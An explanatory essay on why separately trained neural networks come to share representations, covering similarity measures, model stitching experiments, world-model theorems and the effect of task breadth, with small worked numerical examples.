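# Task generality, model capacity and simplicity bias as causes of shared representations in neural networks

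## What it means for two networks to share a representation, and the three proposed causes

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to encode the same inputs in similar ways. It occurs across networks that differ in size, design, training data and purpose, and to some degree between networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes three causes. Training on many tasks may leave few encodings that work for all of them. Large models may reach a common optimum that small models miss. Networks may also have an inherent bias toward simple solutions, which leads them to the same one. Other researchers attribute convergence to noise in the training process, or argue that networks can perform equally well while encoding their inputs quite differently.

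### Training and representations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand object names. It does this in a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers the previous layer produced, computes many different weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear operation to each sum. The unit that computes one of these sums is called a neuron, and the number it passes on is called its activity.

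Training begins with random weights. A loss function measures how bad the network's output is. For a labelled photograph, the loss is low if the network gives a high probability to the right name. The training algorithm, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with further batches until the loss stops falling. Training doesn't require labels. For example, a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar encodings to two altered copies of one photograph and dissimilar encodings to copies of different photographs. A random number called the seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs with the same design and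 data but different seeds finish with different weights.

In the engineering sense, a network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activities that the input produces there. A layer with 512 neurons represents each photograph as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Philosophers of mind usually require more than a correlation between an inner state and something in the world before they call that state a representation. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between two networks does not by itself settle what either of them represents.

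### Measures of similarity

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the seventh neuron of one network has no special relation to the seventh neuron of another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) observe in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that one can also multiply a layer's activities by any invertible matrix, multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse, and get the same output. A useful measure of similarity therefore has to ignore some differences, and choosing which ones is a substantive decision. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, sort several dozen measures by the differences they ignore. Three kinds of difference matter for this dispute. A rotation turns the cloud of points (the technical term, orthogonal transformation, also covers mirror images and reorderings of the neurons). Uniform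 scaling enlarges or shrinks the cloud by the same factor in every direction. An invertible linear map can also stretch the cloud in one direction and squeeze it in another, as long as a second linear map could undo the change.

Four photographs make a small example: a white dog, a black dog, a white car and a black car. Suppose that a two-neuron layer in network A puts them, in that order, at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first neuron separates dogs from cars and the second separates white from black, and the gap between dogs and cars is three times as wide as the gap between white and black. Three other networks see the same photographs:

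- Network B has A's arrangement after a quarter turn and a doubling in size: (−2, 6), (2, 6), (−2, −6), (2, −6).
- Network C has A's proportions reversed, so that colour makes the wider gap: (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3), (−1, −3).
- Network D agrees with A about the dogs, but has the white car at (−2, 0) and the black car at (−4, 0).

Many comparisons start from the kernel, the table of inner products between all pairs of inputs under one representation. An inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For the two dogs in network A, it is 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8. The white dog's row in A's kernel lists its inner products with itself, the black dog, the white car and the black car, which are 10, 8, −8 and −10. In C the row is 10, −8, 8 and −10, so the white dog is more similar to the white car than to the black dog. Every entry in B's kernel is four times the entry in A's, because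 rotation doesn't change inner products and doubling both vectors multiplies them by four. Huh and colleagues count two representations as the same when their kernels match, and they use "alignment" to mean how similar two kernels are under a stated measure.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, scores two kernels as wholes. One first shifts each representation so that its average is zero, which is already the case in the example. If K and L are the resulting kernels, then

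CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe the result as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. For A and B the factor of four cancels and CKA is 1. For A and C, the white dog's row adds 100 − 64 − 64 + 100 = 72 to the top of the fraction and 328 to each of the two sums below it. The other three rows add the same amounts, so CKA is 72/328, or about 0.22. CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, then, but it falls when one representation is an unevenly stretched copy of the other.

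Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons to count stretching as a difference, even though the next layer can undo it. First, if a measure ignores every invertible linear map, and a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison, the measure gives the same score to every representation whose input vectors are linearly independent, because a linear map can carry any one of them onto any other. Second, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so the relative size of the directions affects what a network learns. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks with different random starts develop similar directions of high variance. In the example, it seems right to record that A sorts mainly by kind of object and C mainly by colour.

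The mutual nearest-neighbour score, the main measure of Huh and colleagues, discards most of the kernel. For each input, it compares the k nearest inputs under the first representation with the k nearest under the second and takes the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. With k = 1, the white dog's nearest neighbour is the black dog in A, B and D, and the white car in C. The other photographs' nearest neighbours also match across A, B and D but differ in C, so A scores 1 against B, 1 against D and 0 against C. This measure also ignores rotation and uniform scaling and is sensitive to uneven stretching. As long as the lists stay the same, it also ignores the order of the neighbours within a list, their exact distances and the layout of distant points. Huh and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it may not matter exactly how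 far a model places an orange from Bill Gates. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. When they used a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours, the trend between vision and language models grew clearer as they included fewer neighbours.

Linear predictivity is the share of the variance in one representation that the best linear map from the other accounts for. Between A and C it is 100 per cent in both directions, because multiplying one coordinate by three and dividing the other by three turns either representation into the other. Applying an invertible linear map to the predicting representation never changes the score. Stretching the predicted representation can change it, because the stretched direction then makes up more of the variance to be explained. The measure is also asymmetric. A linear map from A accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in D, while a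 linear map from D accounts for 91 per cent of the variance in A. With more neurons than inputs, the fit can be perfect for trivial reasons, so a high score means little unless the map also works on inputs that were not used to fit it.

| Compared with network A | Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | CKA | Linear predictivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: rotated and doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: unevenly stretched | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |
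| D: cars rearranged | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 from A to D, 0.91 from D to A |

Model stitching tests whether two networks' representations are interchangeable, rather than comparing their vectors directly. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed it further in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. Researchers freeze the weights of two trained networks, connect the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through a small new layer, and train only the new layer. The stitching penalty is the error of the joined network minus the error of the network that supplied the late layers. A penalty near zero means that the late layers work about as well with the other network's early layers as with their own.

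The new layer determines which differences stitching ignores. If it may only rotate, the test ignores rotations. If it may apply any linear map, the test ignores all invertible linear maps, and the early layers of C would work in A without loss. Stitching also ignores anything that the late layers don't use. If A's late layers only have to tell dogs from cars, network D would stitch to them without loss, even though no linear map turns D's points into A's. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. CKA falls, but the stitching layer discards the noise. However, a stitching layer that was too powerful would learn the task by itself and make any two networks look compatible. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially when the untrained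 part included many layers.

The measures disagree on real networks as well. Bansal and colleagues compared two networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. One learned from the labels throughout, and the other learned its representation by contrastive learning. CKA between them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, yet stitching reduced accuracy by at most 3 per cent. The way a network learns could therefore appear to have a large effect on its representation if judged by CKA alone but a small one if judged by stitching alone, so any claim of convergence is relative to the measure used.

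### The finding to be explained

In their main experiment on images, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. These were 17 vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them to one another, 60 ResNets, an older design, trained contrastively on various collections of real and synthetic images, and one ResNet with random weights. The team tested every model on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, whose images range from everyday photographs to specialised images. For each task they trained a linear classifier on the model's representation and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best score in the set. They then computed mutual nearest-neighbour scores, with k = 10, on 1,000 photographs of places that were not part of the benchmark.

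Models that solved many tasks formed a tight cluster of similar representations, while models that solved few were scattered. Most of the other similarity measures tested ranked the pairs of vision models in much the same way, so this result does not depend on the choice of nearest neighbours. It does not identify the cause, because the models vary in size, design, training method and training images. Forty-nine of the 78 share one small design and one loss function and differ mainly in the images they learned from, while the vision transformers range from tiny to giant and were trained with several methods.

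The second experiment compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then tested whether pictures that are neighbours in a vision model's representation have captions that are neighbours in a language model's. This comparison works even if neither model has seen the other's kind of data, because each picture is paired with a caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it aligned with the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Language models that aligned more closely with a strong vision model also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Alignment was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained on images paired with text, and it dropped after CLIP was trained further on image labels alone.

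The level of agreement was still low, though well above chance. The score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Chance would give about 0.01, by the formula in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which also shows that model size can inflate raw similarity scores. Part of the gap must come from the captions, which omit most of what a picture shows. When Huh and colleagues tested another set of images, longer and more detailed captions gave higher alignment. They leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference, and *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) calls the alignment found so far rather weak. The language models in the main comparison were also early open ones, such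 as BLOOM and the first LLaMA, so the score is a starting point from 2024, and it is mainly the direction of the trend that needs explaining.

### Three hypotheses and one formula

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* ties its three explanations to the standard description of training as a search for a minimum:

f* = argmin over f in F of { E[L(f, x)] + R(f) }, with x drawn from the dataset.

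F is the function class, the set of functions that a given network design can compute under some setting of its weights. L(f, x) is the loss of the function f on the example x, and E[L(f, x)] is the average loss over the dataset. R(f) is the regularizer, a term that penalizes some functions more than others regardless of their loss. A common example is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. "Argmin" means the function that minimizes the sum of the average loss and the regularizer, and f* is that function, the trained model. Each hypothesis concerns a different part of this expression.

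The multitask scaling hypothesis concerns the dataset and the loss L. It holds that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so models trained on broader data and objectives have fewer ways to differ. An objective can be broad without anyone listing the tasks. For example, predicting the next word of any text requires grammar, facts and arithmetic at different points.

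The capacity hypothesis holds that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to converge to a shared representation. It concerns the function class F and the search for the minimum. If a best representation exists, a larger F is more likely to contain it or something close to it, whereas two small models may be limited to different approximations of it.

The simplicity bias hypothesis concerns R. It holds that networks favour simple fits to the data, and that this preference strengthens as they grow, so larger models converge to a smaller set of solutions. Here R includes both explicit penalties, such as weight decay, and implicit regularization, which is a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the written objective. Explicit penalties may account for part of the preference for simplicity, but the hypothesis relies mainly on implicit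 regularization.

The formula selects a function from inputs to outputs, but that function does not determine the representations inside the network that computes it. In the example of the invertible matrix and its inverse, the inner vectors change but the output stays the same. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can agree on all their training data and still differ internally. They propose that a preference for simplicity might stop a very large model from using its extra capacity for a complicated representation of its own. Capacity alone does not obviously favour convergence, because a larger F is more likely to contain the optimum but also contains more ways of fitting the same data.

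In their position paper, Huh and colleagues support each of the three causes with reasoning and earlier results, but they do not test the causes separately. In both of their experiments, large, broadly trained, competent models were more alike than small, narrowly trained, weak ones. All three hypotheses predict this pattern, so the experiments could hardly distinguish between them.

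## The argument that competent models must represent the world alike

Convergence may need no special cause. If a network can perform well only by capturing how the world is, and there is only one world, then good networks have to agree, whatever their size or training. Bansal and colleagues named the predicted outcome the Anna Karenina scenario, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel, in which all happy families are alike. In this scenario all well-performing networks have roughly the same internal representations, even if their starting weights, designs, data and objectives differ. At the opposite extreme is the "snowflakes" scenario, in which a vast number of networks perform well and their internals are incompatible. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* adds the link to the world: the representation that successful networks share is a statistical model of the reality behind the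 data. Written out, the argument is:

1. A network performs well across a wide range of tasks only if it captures the structure of the world on which those tasks depend.
2. There is only one such structure.
3. Therefore, networks that perform well across a wide range of tasks share a representation of it.

### The stitching experiments

Bansal and colleagues predicted from the scenario that the early layers of one successful network would work inside another, and that the early layers of a better network would improve a worse one.

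To test the first prediction, they trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The designs included ResNets of three widths, a ResNet with 164 layers, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. They replaced a growing number of one network's early layers with those of the other, training a new stitching layer each time. On CIFAR-10, the error rose by at most about 3 per cent, wherever they joined the networks. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, they joined networks trained without labels, by three different methods, to a network trained with labels. The error rose by at most 5 per cent.

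The second prediction also held. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but early layers from a narrow network did not improve a wide one. Theory did not guarantee this, because a network trained on few images might have relied on simple features, such as a patch of sky, while one trained on many images relied on complex features, such as a furry ear. The weaker network's late layers could not then have used the stronger network's features.

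In a further experiment, some networks learned only to tell animals from objects, and others learned from labels of which half were random. The first half of their layers still worked about as well in a normal ten-class network as that network's own early layers, but their later layers did not work as well.

Agreement in the very first layers is weak evidence, because even an untrained network's first layers can be stitched to a trained network with little loss of accuracy. The pairs with different seeds also don't establish what causes the agreement. Exponentially many settings of the weights fit the training images, and some might do so by memorizing them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is biased toward settings with compatible internal representations. If so, the shared representation depends partly on the training procedure, whereas in the Anna Karenina argument it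 follows from good performance alone.

### What a successful stitch shows

Doubts about the method began when Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found that the late layers of one network could often feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy, although layers at different depths are supposed to do different work. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, then tested stitching by using it to find the most similar layer to each layer within the same network, which should be the layer itself. When they trained the stitching layer on the classification task, as Bansal and colleagues had done, the method picked the right layer only 64 per cent of the time in ResNets and 24 per cent in small vision transformers. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to the stitching layer, which learns to produce vectors unlike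 any that the late layers normally receive but that still lead to the right answers.

Fitting the stitching layer to reproduce the receiving network's own activity, a method called direct matching, removed the failures. Between ResNets with different seeds, direct matching found the corresponding layer 66 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for ordinary stitching and 96 per cent for CKA. So ResNets with different seeds do seem to resemble each other layer by layer. For the transformers, no measure found the corresponding layer more than 35 per cent of the time.

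Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, asked whether networks that stitch well must have picked up the same information. They made images in which each handwritten digit has its own background colour, so either shape or colour is enough to identify it. One network had learned to use only shape and others only colour. On these images, the early layers of every colour network could replace those of the shape network without hurting its performance. This was true even of a colour network trained on plain patches of colour, with no digits.

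Smith and colleagues then trained stitching layers on tasks that the receiving network had never learned. The early layers of a network trained on photographs, connected to the final layer of a birdsong classifier, sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88 per cent accuracy, while the birdsong classifier scored 78 per cent on its own ten birds. Clusters of random noise, one for each class, gave 100 per cent accuracy when fed into the later layers of an ImageNet network. When a digit classifier was stitched to itself, the stitching layer could be trained to make it label every 7 as an 8. They conclude that stitching succeeds largely because the vectors form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent. When they added noise until the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. A failed stitch is also inconclusive, because training may have missed a map that exists.

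The colour and shape networks also cast doubt on the claim that there is only one structure to capture, because the images contain two patterns that predict the label equally well and a network can succeed with either. A defender of the argument can reply that this is a single, narrow task, and the colour network does fail once colours and digits vary independently. The reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend on how wide a range of tasks the networks must perform.

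*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a stricter test. For each training photograph, the researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the first network encodes the result almost exactly as it encodes the photograph. They train the stitching layer to reproduce the second network's responses to these artificial images, then test it on real photographs. If the second network relies on different features from the first, it responds quite differently to an artificial image than to the original photograph, so the stitching layer learns a map that fails on real photographs.

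The second network in the main comparison was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Standard stitching rated its deep layers as highly similar to those of a network that had learned to classify images by coloured pixels planted in them. Under the stricter test, that similarity quickly fell to chance. The results for the other networks were plausible, as a network with a different seed lost less similarity than one trained by contrastive learning. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image designed to cause errors, agreed with one another more than ordinary networks did. There is no independent measure of true similarity to check these scores against, and all the networks were image classifiers.

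*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses the alignment of two networks' kernels to bound the error after stitching them, so networks with similar geometry should stitch well. But networks can also stitch well without similar geometry. In the comparison of labelled with contrastive training, stitching penalties stayed low even at a CKA of 0.35.

### Theorems about what capable agents must know

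The best formal support for the argument is for its first premise, that competence requires a model of the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision from partial observations, such as a doctor who grades patients' risk from their signs and medical history. The paper describes the environment with a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others and with what probabilities. The environment may shift, as when the doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. An agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best achievable score.

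Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of shifts, its decisions alone determine an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact if the agent is optimal, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret. In the proof, they mix shifts in varying proportions and find the proportions at which the agent changes its decision. These proportions determine the probabilities in the causal model.

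The assumptions are demanding. The shifts include changes to every variable in the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect they could drop the second condition. The agent is told which shift has occurred, which makes its task easier, so the result also applies to agents that cope without being told.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead of the environment. Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every such goal the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines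 an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability one half and an agent that achieves 90 per cent of the best success rate, the error is at most about 0.11 if n is 51 and about 0.05 if n is 201. The method gives the agent either-or goals, in which it might have to commit in advance to a certain action leading to a certain state either at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. A competent agent usually picks the likelier option, so changing the threshold reveals roughly what the probability is.

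Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals but whose choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

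If two agents' estimates are each within 0.05 of the true probability, they are within 0.1 of each other, so competent agents in this setting must share information about the world. What they must share depends on what they must be able to do. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal without its policy revealing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, while an agent that copes with shifts must have that knowledge. Agents can also receive different information through their senses. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* concedes that touch conveys shape but not colour, which may stop models with different sensors from fully converging.

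The proofs of both theorems recover the model from the agent's behavior, without using its internal activity. They don't show how the agent stores the information or whether it uses it to plan.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closer to internal states. The agent now sees only part of its environment, and its past observations and actions affect its choices only through its memory. It must bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Suppose the event has a 75 per cent chance after one history and a 25 per cent chance after another. An agent that can tell the histories apart wins 75 per cent of the time. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so it wins only half the time on average, a third less often than it could. An agent with low regret must therefore have a different memory after each of these histories.

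Nayebi then compares two agents that face the same bets, both with regret approaching zero. If two histories differ in which confident bets are right, the evaluation must include a bet that exposes the difference. Each agent's memory must also be minimal, meaning it separates two histories only when a confident bet depends on the distinction. Under these conditions, both memories sort the histories into the same groups, so an invertible map connects their states. The result covers only histories that occur in the evaluation.

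The argument depends heavily on minimality. Low regret prevents a memory from merging the groups and minimality prevents it from splitting them, so the match follows. It isn't clear that trained networks are minimal. The network that learned only to tell animals from objects had early layers that supported ten classes, so those layers kept distinctions that its task didn't require. The shared content is also coarse. If a bet counts as confident at 75 per cent, a minimal memory need not separate a history that makes the event 80 per cent likely from one that makes it 99 per cent likely.

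### Same information, same geometry, same units

The claim that good networks "share a representation" can mean at least three things. Two networks have the same information about a set of inputs if either network's vector for an input determines the other's. They have the same geometry if their kernels match, apart from overall scale. They have the same units if each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other that responds to the inputs the same way, apart from scale and sign, which can differ from neuron to neuron.

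Two networks can hold the same information about the four photographs from the earlier example and still arrange them very differently. In network A, the first coordinate is 3 for dogs and −3 for cars, and the second is 1 for white and −1 for black. Network E could put the white dog at (3, 1), the black dog at (−3, −1), the white car at (−3, 1) and the black car at (3, −1). E keeps all the information in A, because multiplying E's two coordinates gives A's first coordinate, and the second coordinates are equal. But the white dog's nearest neighbour is the black dog in A and the black car in E. The mutual nearest-neighbour score between A and E is 0, CKA is about 0.01, and the best linear map in either direction accounts for only 10 per cent of the variance.

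| Compared with network A | Same information | Same geometry | Same units |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: quarter turn, doubled | yes | yes | yes |
| A itself after an eighth of a turn | yes | yes | no, each neuron mixes kind and colour |
| C: unevenly stretched | yes | no | yes |
| E: scrambled | yes | no | one neuron of two |

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one into the other, which is a looser standard than matching kernels. They call two layers strongly aligned if the individual units match. C is weakly aligned with A, but E is not.

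The rule that connects A and E is short, but an invertible map between two larger sets of vectors can be as complicated as a cipher. An encrypted text contains everything in the original for a reader who has the key, although passages that were similar before encryption may no longer look similar. Nayebi's isomorphism result does not rule out two memories related in this way. Yamins and Nayebi note that the result leaves the complexity of the map open, and they derive linear maps for minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks.

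There is some reason to expect real networks to share more than information. Each neuron starts from a weighted sum of the previous layer's activities, and no weighted sum of E's two coordinates separates the dogs from the cars. A network that had to name the animal or vehicle in its next step therefore could not use E. But it could use A or C equally well, and the CKA between them is only 0.22. The Anna Karenina argument therefore needs a further premise to get from shared information to shared geometry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers three candidates: the breadth of the tasks, the size of the networks and a bias toward simple solutions.

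## The case for task breadth: more tasks leave fewer workable representations

Any representation that works for two tasks also works for the first alone, so adding a task can shrink the set of workable representations but never enlarge it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* bases its multitask scaling hypothesis on this fact and treats each training example and each objective as a constraint. Huh and colleagues expect only a very small set of solutions to remain with internet-scale data. They also expect these solutions to generalize better, because a model that fits more data captures more of the process that generated it.

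An earlier form of this idea in neuroscience is the contravariance principle, proposed by the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins. They asked when a network trained on a task can help to explain a brain that performs the same task. They call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A harder task therefore never has more solutions than an easier one, and the principle is named for this inverse relation. For example, a great variety of networks can tell two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background, so success at that task is poor evidence that a network works the way a monkey's visual system does. Success at sorting photographs into a thousand categories, a harder task, is better evidence. Cao and Yamins therefore advise neuroscientists to study difficult, natural tasks from the start, rather than follow the usual practice of reducing a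 task to its simplest version.

They describe the principle as a tautology. The claim about the number of solutions is one, but the further claim that the remaining solutions resemble one another is not.

### A plane in three dimensions

A small example shows how the two claims differ. Suppose each input is a point (x₁, x₂, x₃) whose coordinates vary independently and equally around zero. A network computes two features, each a weighted sum of the coordinates, and its later layers receive only those features. Each task is to report a particular weighted sum, such as x₁, and the network can do this if some combination of its two features equals that sum. The weights in each sum define a direction in three-dimensional space, and the directions of the two features span a plane through the origin. The network can perform every task whose direction lies in that plane.

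If x₁ is the only task, the plane must contain the first axis but can tilt around it at any angle, like a page around the spine of a book. One network might keep x₁ and x₂, and another x₁ and x₃. The CKA between them is 0.5, and the best linear map from either accounts for half of the variance in the other. If x₂ is a second task, only one plane contains both axes, so both networks have to use it, and a linear map turns either representation into the other.

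The two tasks do not determine how a network arranges the inputs within the plane. One network could use (3x₁, x₂) and another (x₁, 3x₂). Both networks perform the two tasks perfectly, yet the CKA between them is 0.22, the same as for networks A and C with the four photographs. Computing two features from three coordinates takes six weights. Each task removes one degree of freedom, which leaves four. Two of these are rotation and overall size, which kernel comparisons ignore. The other two are the amount and direction of uneven stretching, which can change both the CKA and the nearest neighbours.

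Adding a third feature, x₃, constrains the representation even less, because the network can keep x₃ even though no task needs it. Two networks trained on x₁ and x₂ might represent the input as (x₁, x₂, 0) and (x₁, x₂, 3x₃). Only the first network's points all lie in the plane. The CKA between the two falls to about 0.16, and a linear map from the first network explains only 18 per cent of the variance in the second.

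### Fewer solutions and similar solutions

A smaller set of solutions can still contain very different ones. In the case with one task, requiring each feature to copy a single coordinate reduces the infinite family of planes to two, but those two are at right angles, as far apart as any pair in the family. Adding constraints cannot increase the greatest difference between two solutions, but it can increase the typical difference if it removes the solutions in the middle and leaves the extremes. Similarity also depends on which solutions training reaches. Networks trained on an easy task could learn similar representations if training always led to the same small part of a large set of solutions.

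The number of tasks is a poor guide to how much they constrain. In the example with two features, x₁ + x₂ would add nothing as a third task, because its direction already lies in the plane. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, work out what this means for a learner who has to find the shared plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions, from noisy data. Suppose that T tasks supply n examples each, that inputs have d dimensions, and that T is no larger than n. In the cases below, the best achievable error is then proportional to

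√( d / (λnT) ),

where λ measures how strongly the whole collection of tasks represents its weakest direction. If half the tasks read x₁ and half read x₂, λ is 1/2, and the error falls as T grows. If all the tasks but one read x₁, λ is 1/T. The T cancels, so a hundred further tasks that read x₁ do nothing to locate the plane. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) proves a related lower bound: if the tasks are not diverse enough, no learner can tell certain different sets of features apart.

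Whether models trained on different tasks learn shared representations depends on whether the tasks draw on the same structure. A network trained on x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ shares no task with one trained on x₁ and x₂, but both need to represent the same plane. A network trained on x₁ and x₃ needs a different plane, so its task constraints lead to a different representation. Shared structure may also explain why models trained on non-overlapping sets of tasks became aligned in the city-map experiment of *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structure and one for following lanes on a motorway may have little in common, and they restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. But two broad collections of tasks could also differ in what they require, so breadth favours shared representations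 only when those requirements overlap.

Training on many tasks can restrict a representation more than the constraints require. *Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) reports experiments comparing training on many tasks with training on one task that depended on every relevant direction. Training on many tasks left 10 to 100 times less weight on irrelevant directions, relative to the weakest relevant one, and made the ratio between the strongest and weakest relevant directions about five times smaller. In these small networks, then, breadth reduced both the spare features and the uneven stretching that the example still allowed.

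*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a result of this kind for an agent that receives noisy measurements of a hidden point in D dimensions. The agent answers yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a boundary the point lies on. Because of the noise, an ideal agent gives a probability near one half when the point seems close to the boundary and near zero or one when it seems far away. Each probability therefore indicates the point's distance from a boundary, and enough of these distances locate the point. If there are at least D questions and their directions span the space, the agent's internal state must contain the best estimate of the point, in a form that a linear map can read approximately. The argument fails without noise, because the answers are then only yes or no and don't indicate distance.

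Under the theorem, the D coordinates also lie at right angles to one another in the internal state, but only if random questions far outnumber dimensions. The internal state there holds one number per question, and evenly spread questions weight every dimension equally. In the experiments, the networks had trainable weights between the internal state and the answers that could have compensated for any stretching, so accuracy alone did not force right angles, but they appeared anyway. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, approached them as the number of questions grew well beyond D, while small transformers reached them as soon as the number of questions matched D. This difference suggests that something besides the tasks contributes to the geometry. Vafidis and colleagues nevertheless regard task diversity as the key factor in convergence.

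### Many tasks in one objective

The multitask scaling hypothesis applies to most large models only if their training objectives contain many tasks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* claims that contrastive learning, masked prediction and next-token prediction do contain many tasks.

The claim about contrastive learning has a proof behind it. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that the data come from hidden classes, such as dogs and bicycles, and that a pair of similar examples consists of two independent draws from one class. The learner never sees the classes. It learns to give an example a higher inner product with its partner than with a randomly chosen third example. Let L be the loss on this objective and τ the probability that two randomly chosen classes are the same. The average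 loss of a linear classifier that has to tell two classes apart is then at most

(L − τ) / (1 − τ).

With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, and a contrastive loss of 0.28 guarantees an average loss of at most 0.2 across the 45 possible pairs of classes. The bound holds because the partner and the third example are noisy estimates of their class averages. Replacing them with those averages cannot raise the expected loss, and a classifier that uses the averages is one way to perform the task.

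One objective thus covers 45 tasks, but these are not 45 independent constraints, because each classifier uses the difference between two class averages, and the differences among ten averages span at most nine dimensions. The guarantee also holds only on average across pairs, and only for classes present in the training data. Arora and colleagues show that contrastive learning can produce a representation far worse than the best one available.

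In masked prediction, a model sees part of an image or text and reconstructs the rest. The hidden part changes at random between examples, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* counts each choice of hidden part as a separate task. It does not measure how independent these tasks are. Reconstructing one patch of sky, for example, is presumably much like reconstructing the patch beside it.

The first evidence on next-token prediction (a token is a word or a piece of one) came from language models' abilities. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained a model on millions of web pages, then gave it documents followed by questions. On a standard question set, it matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the set's 127,000 or more training examples. In *Some intuitions about large language models*, Wei describes next-word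 prediction on large datasets as "massively multi-task learning".

The final step of a language model shows how these tasks constrain its representation. The model turns a passage of text into a context vector and has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The inner product of the context vector and a token's vector gives that token's score, and the scores determine the probabilities. Each token therefore acts like a task whose output depends on one direction of the context vector. Because a vocabulary usually contains many more tokens than the context vector has dimensions, the token vectors can easily span the whole space.

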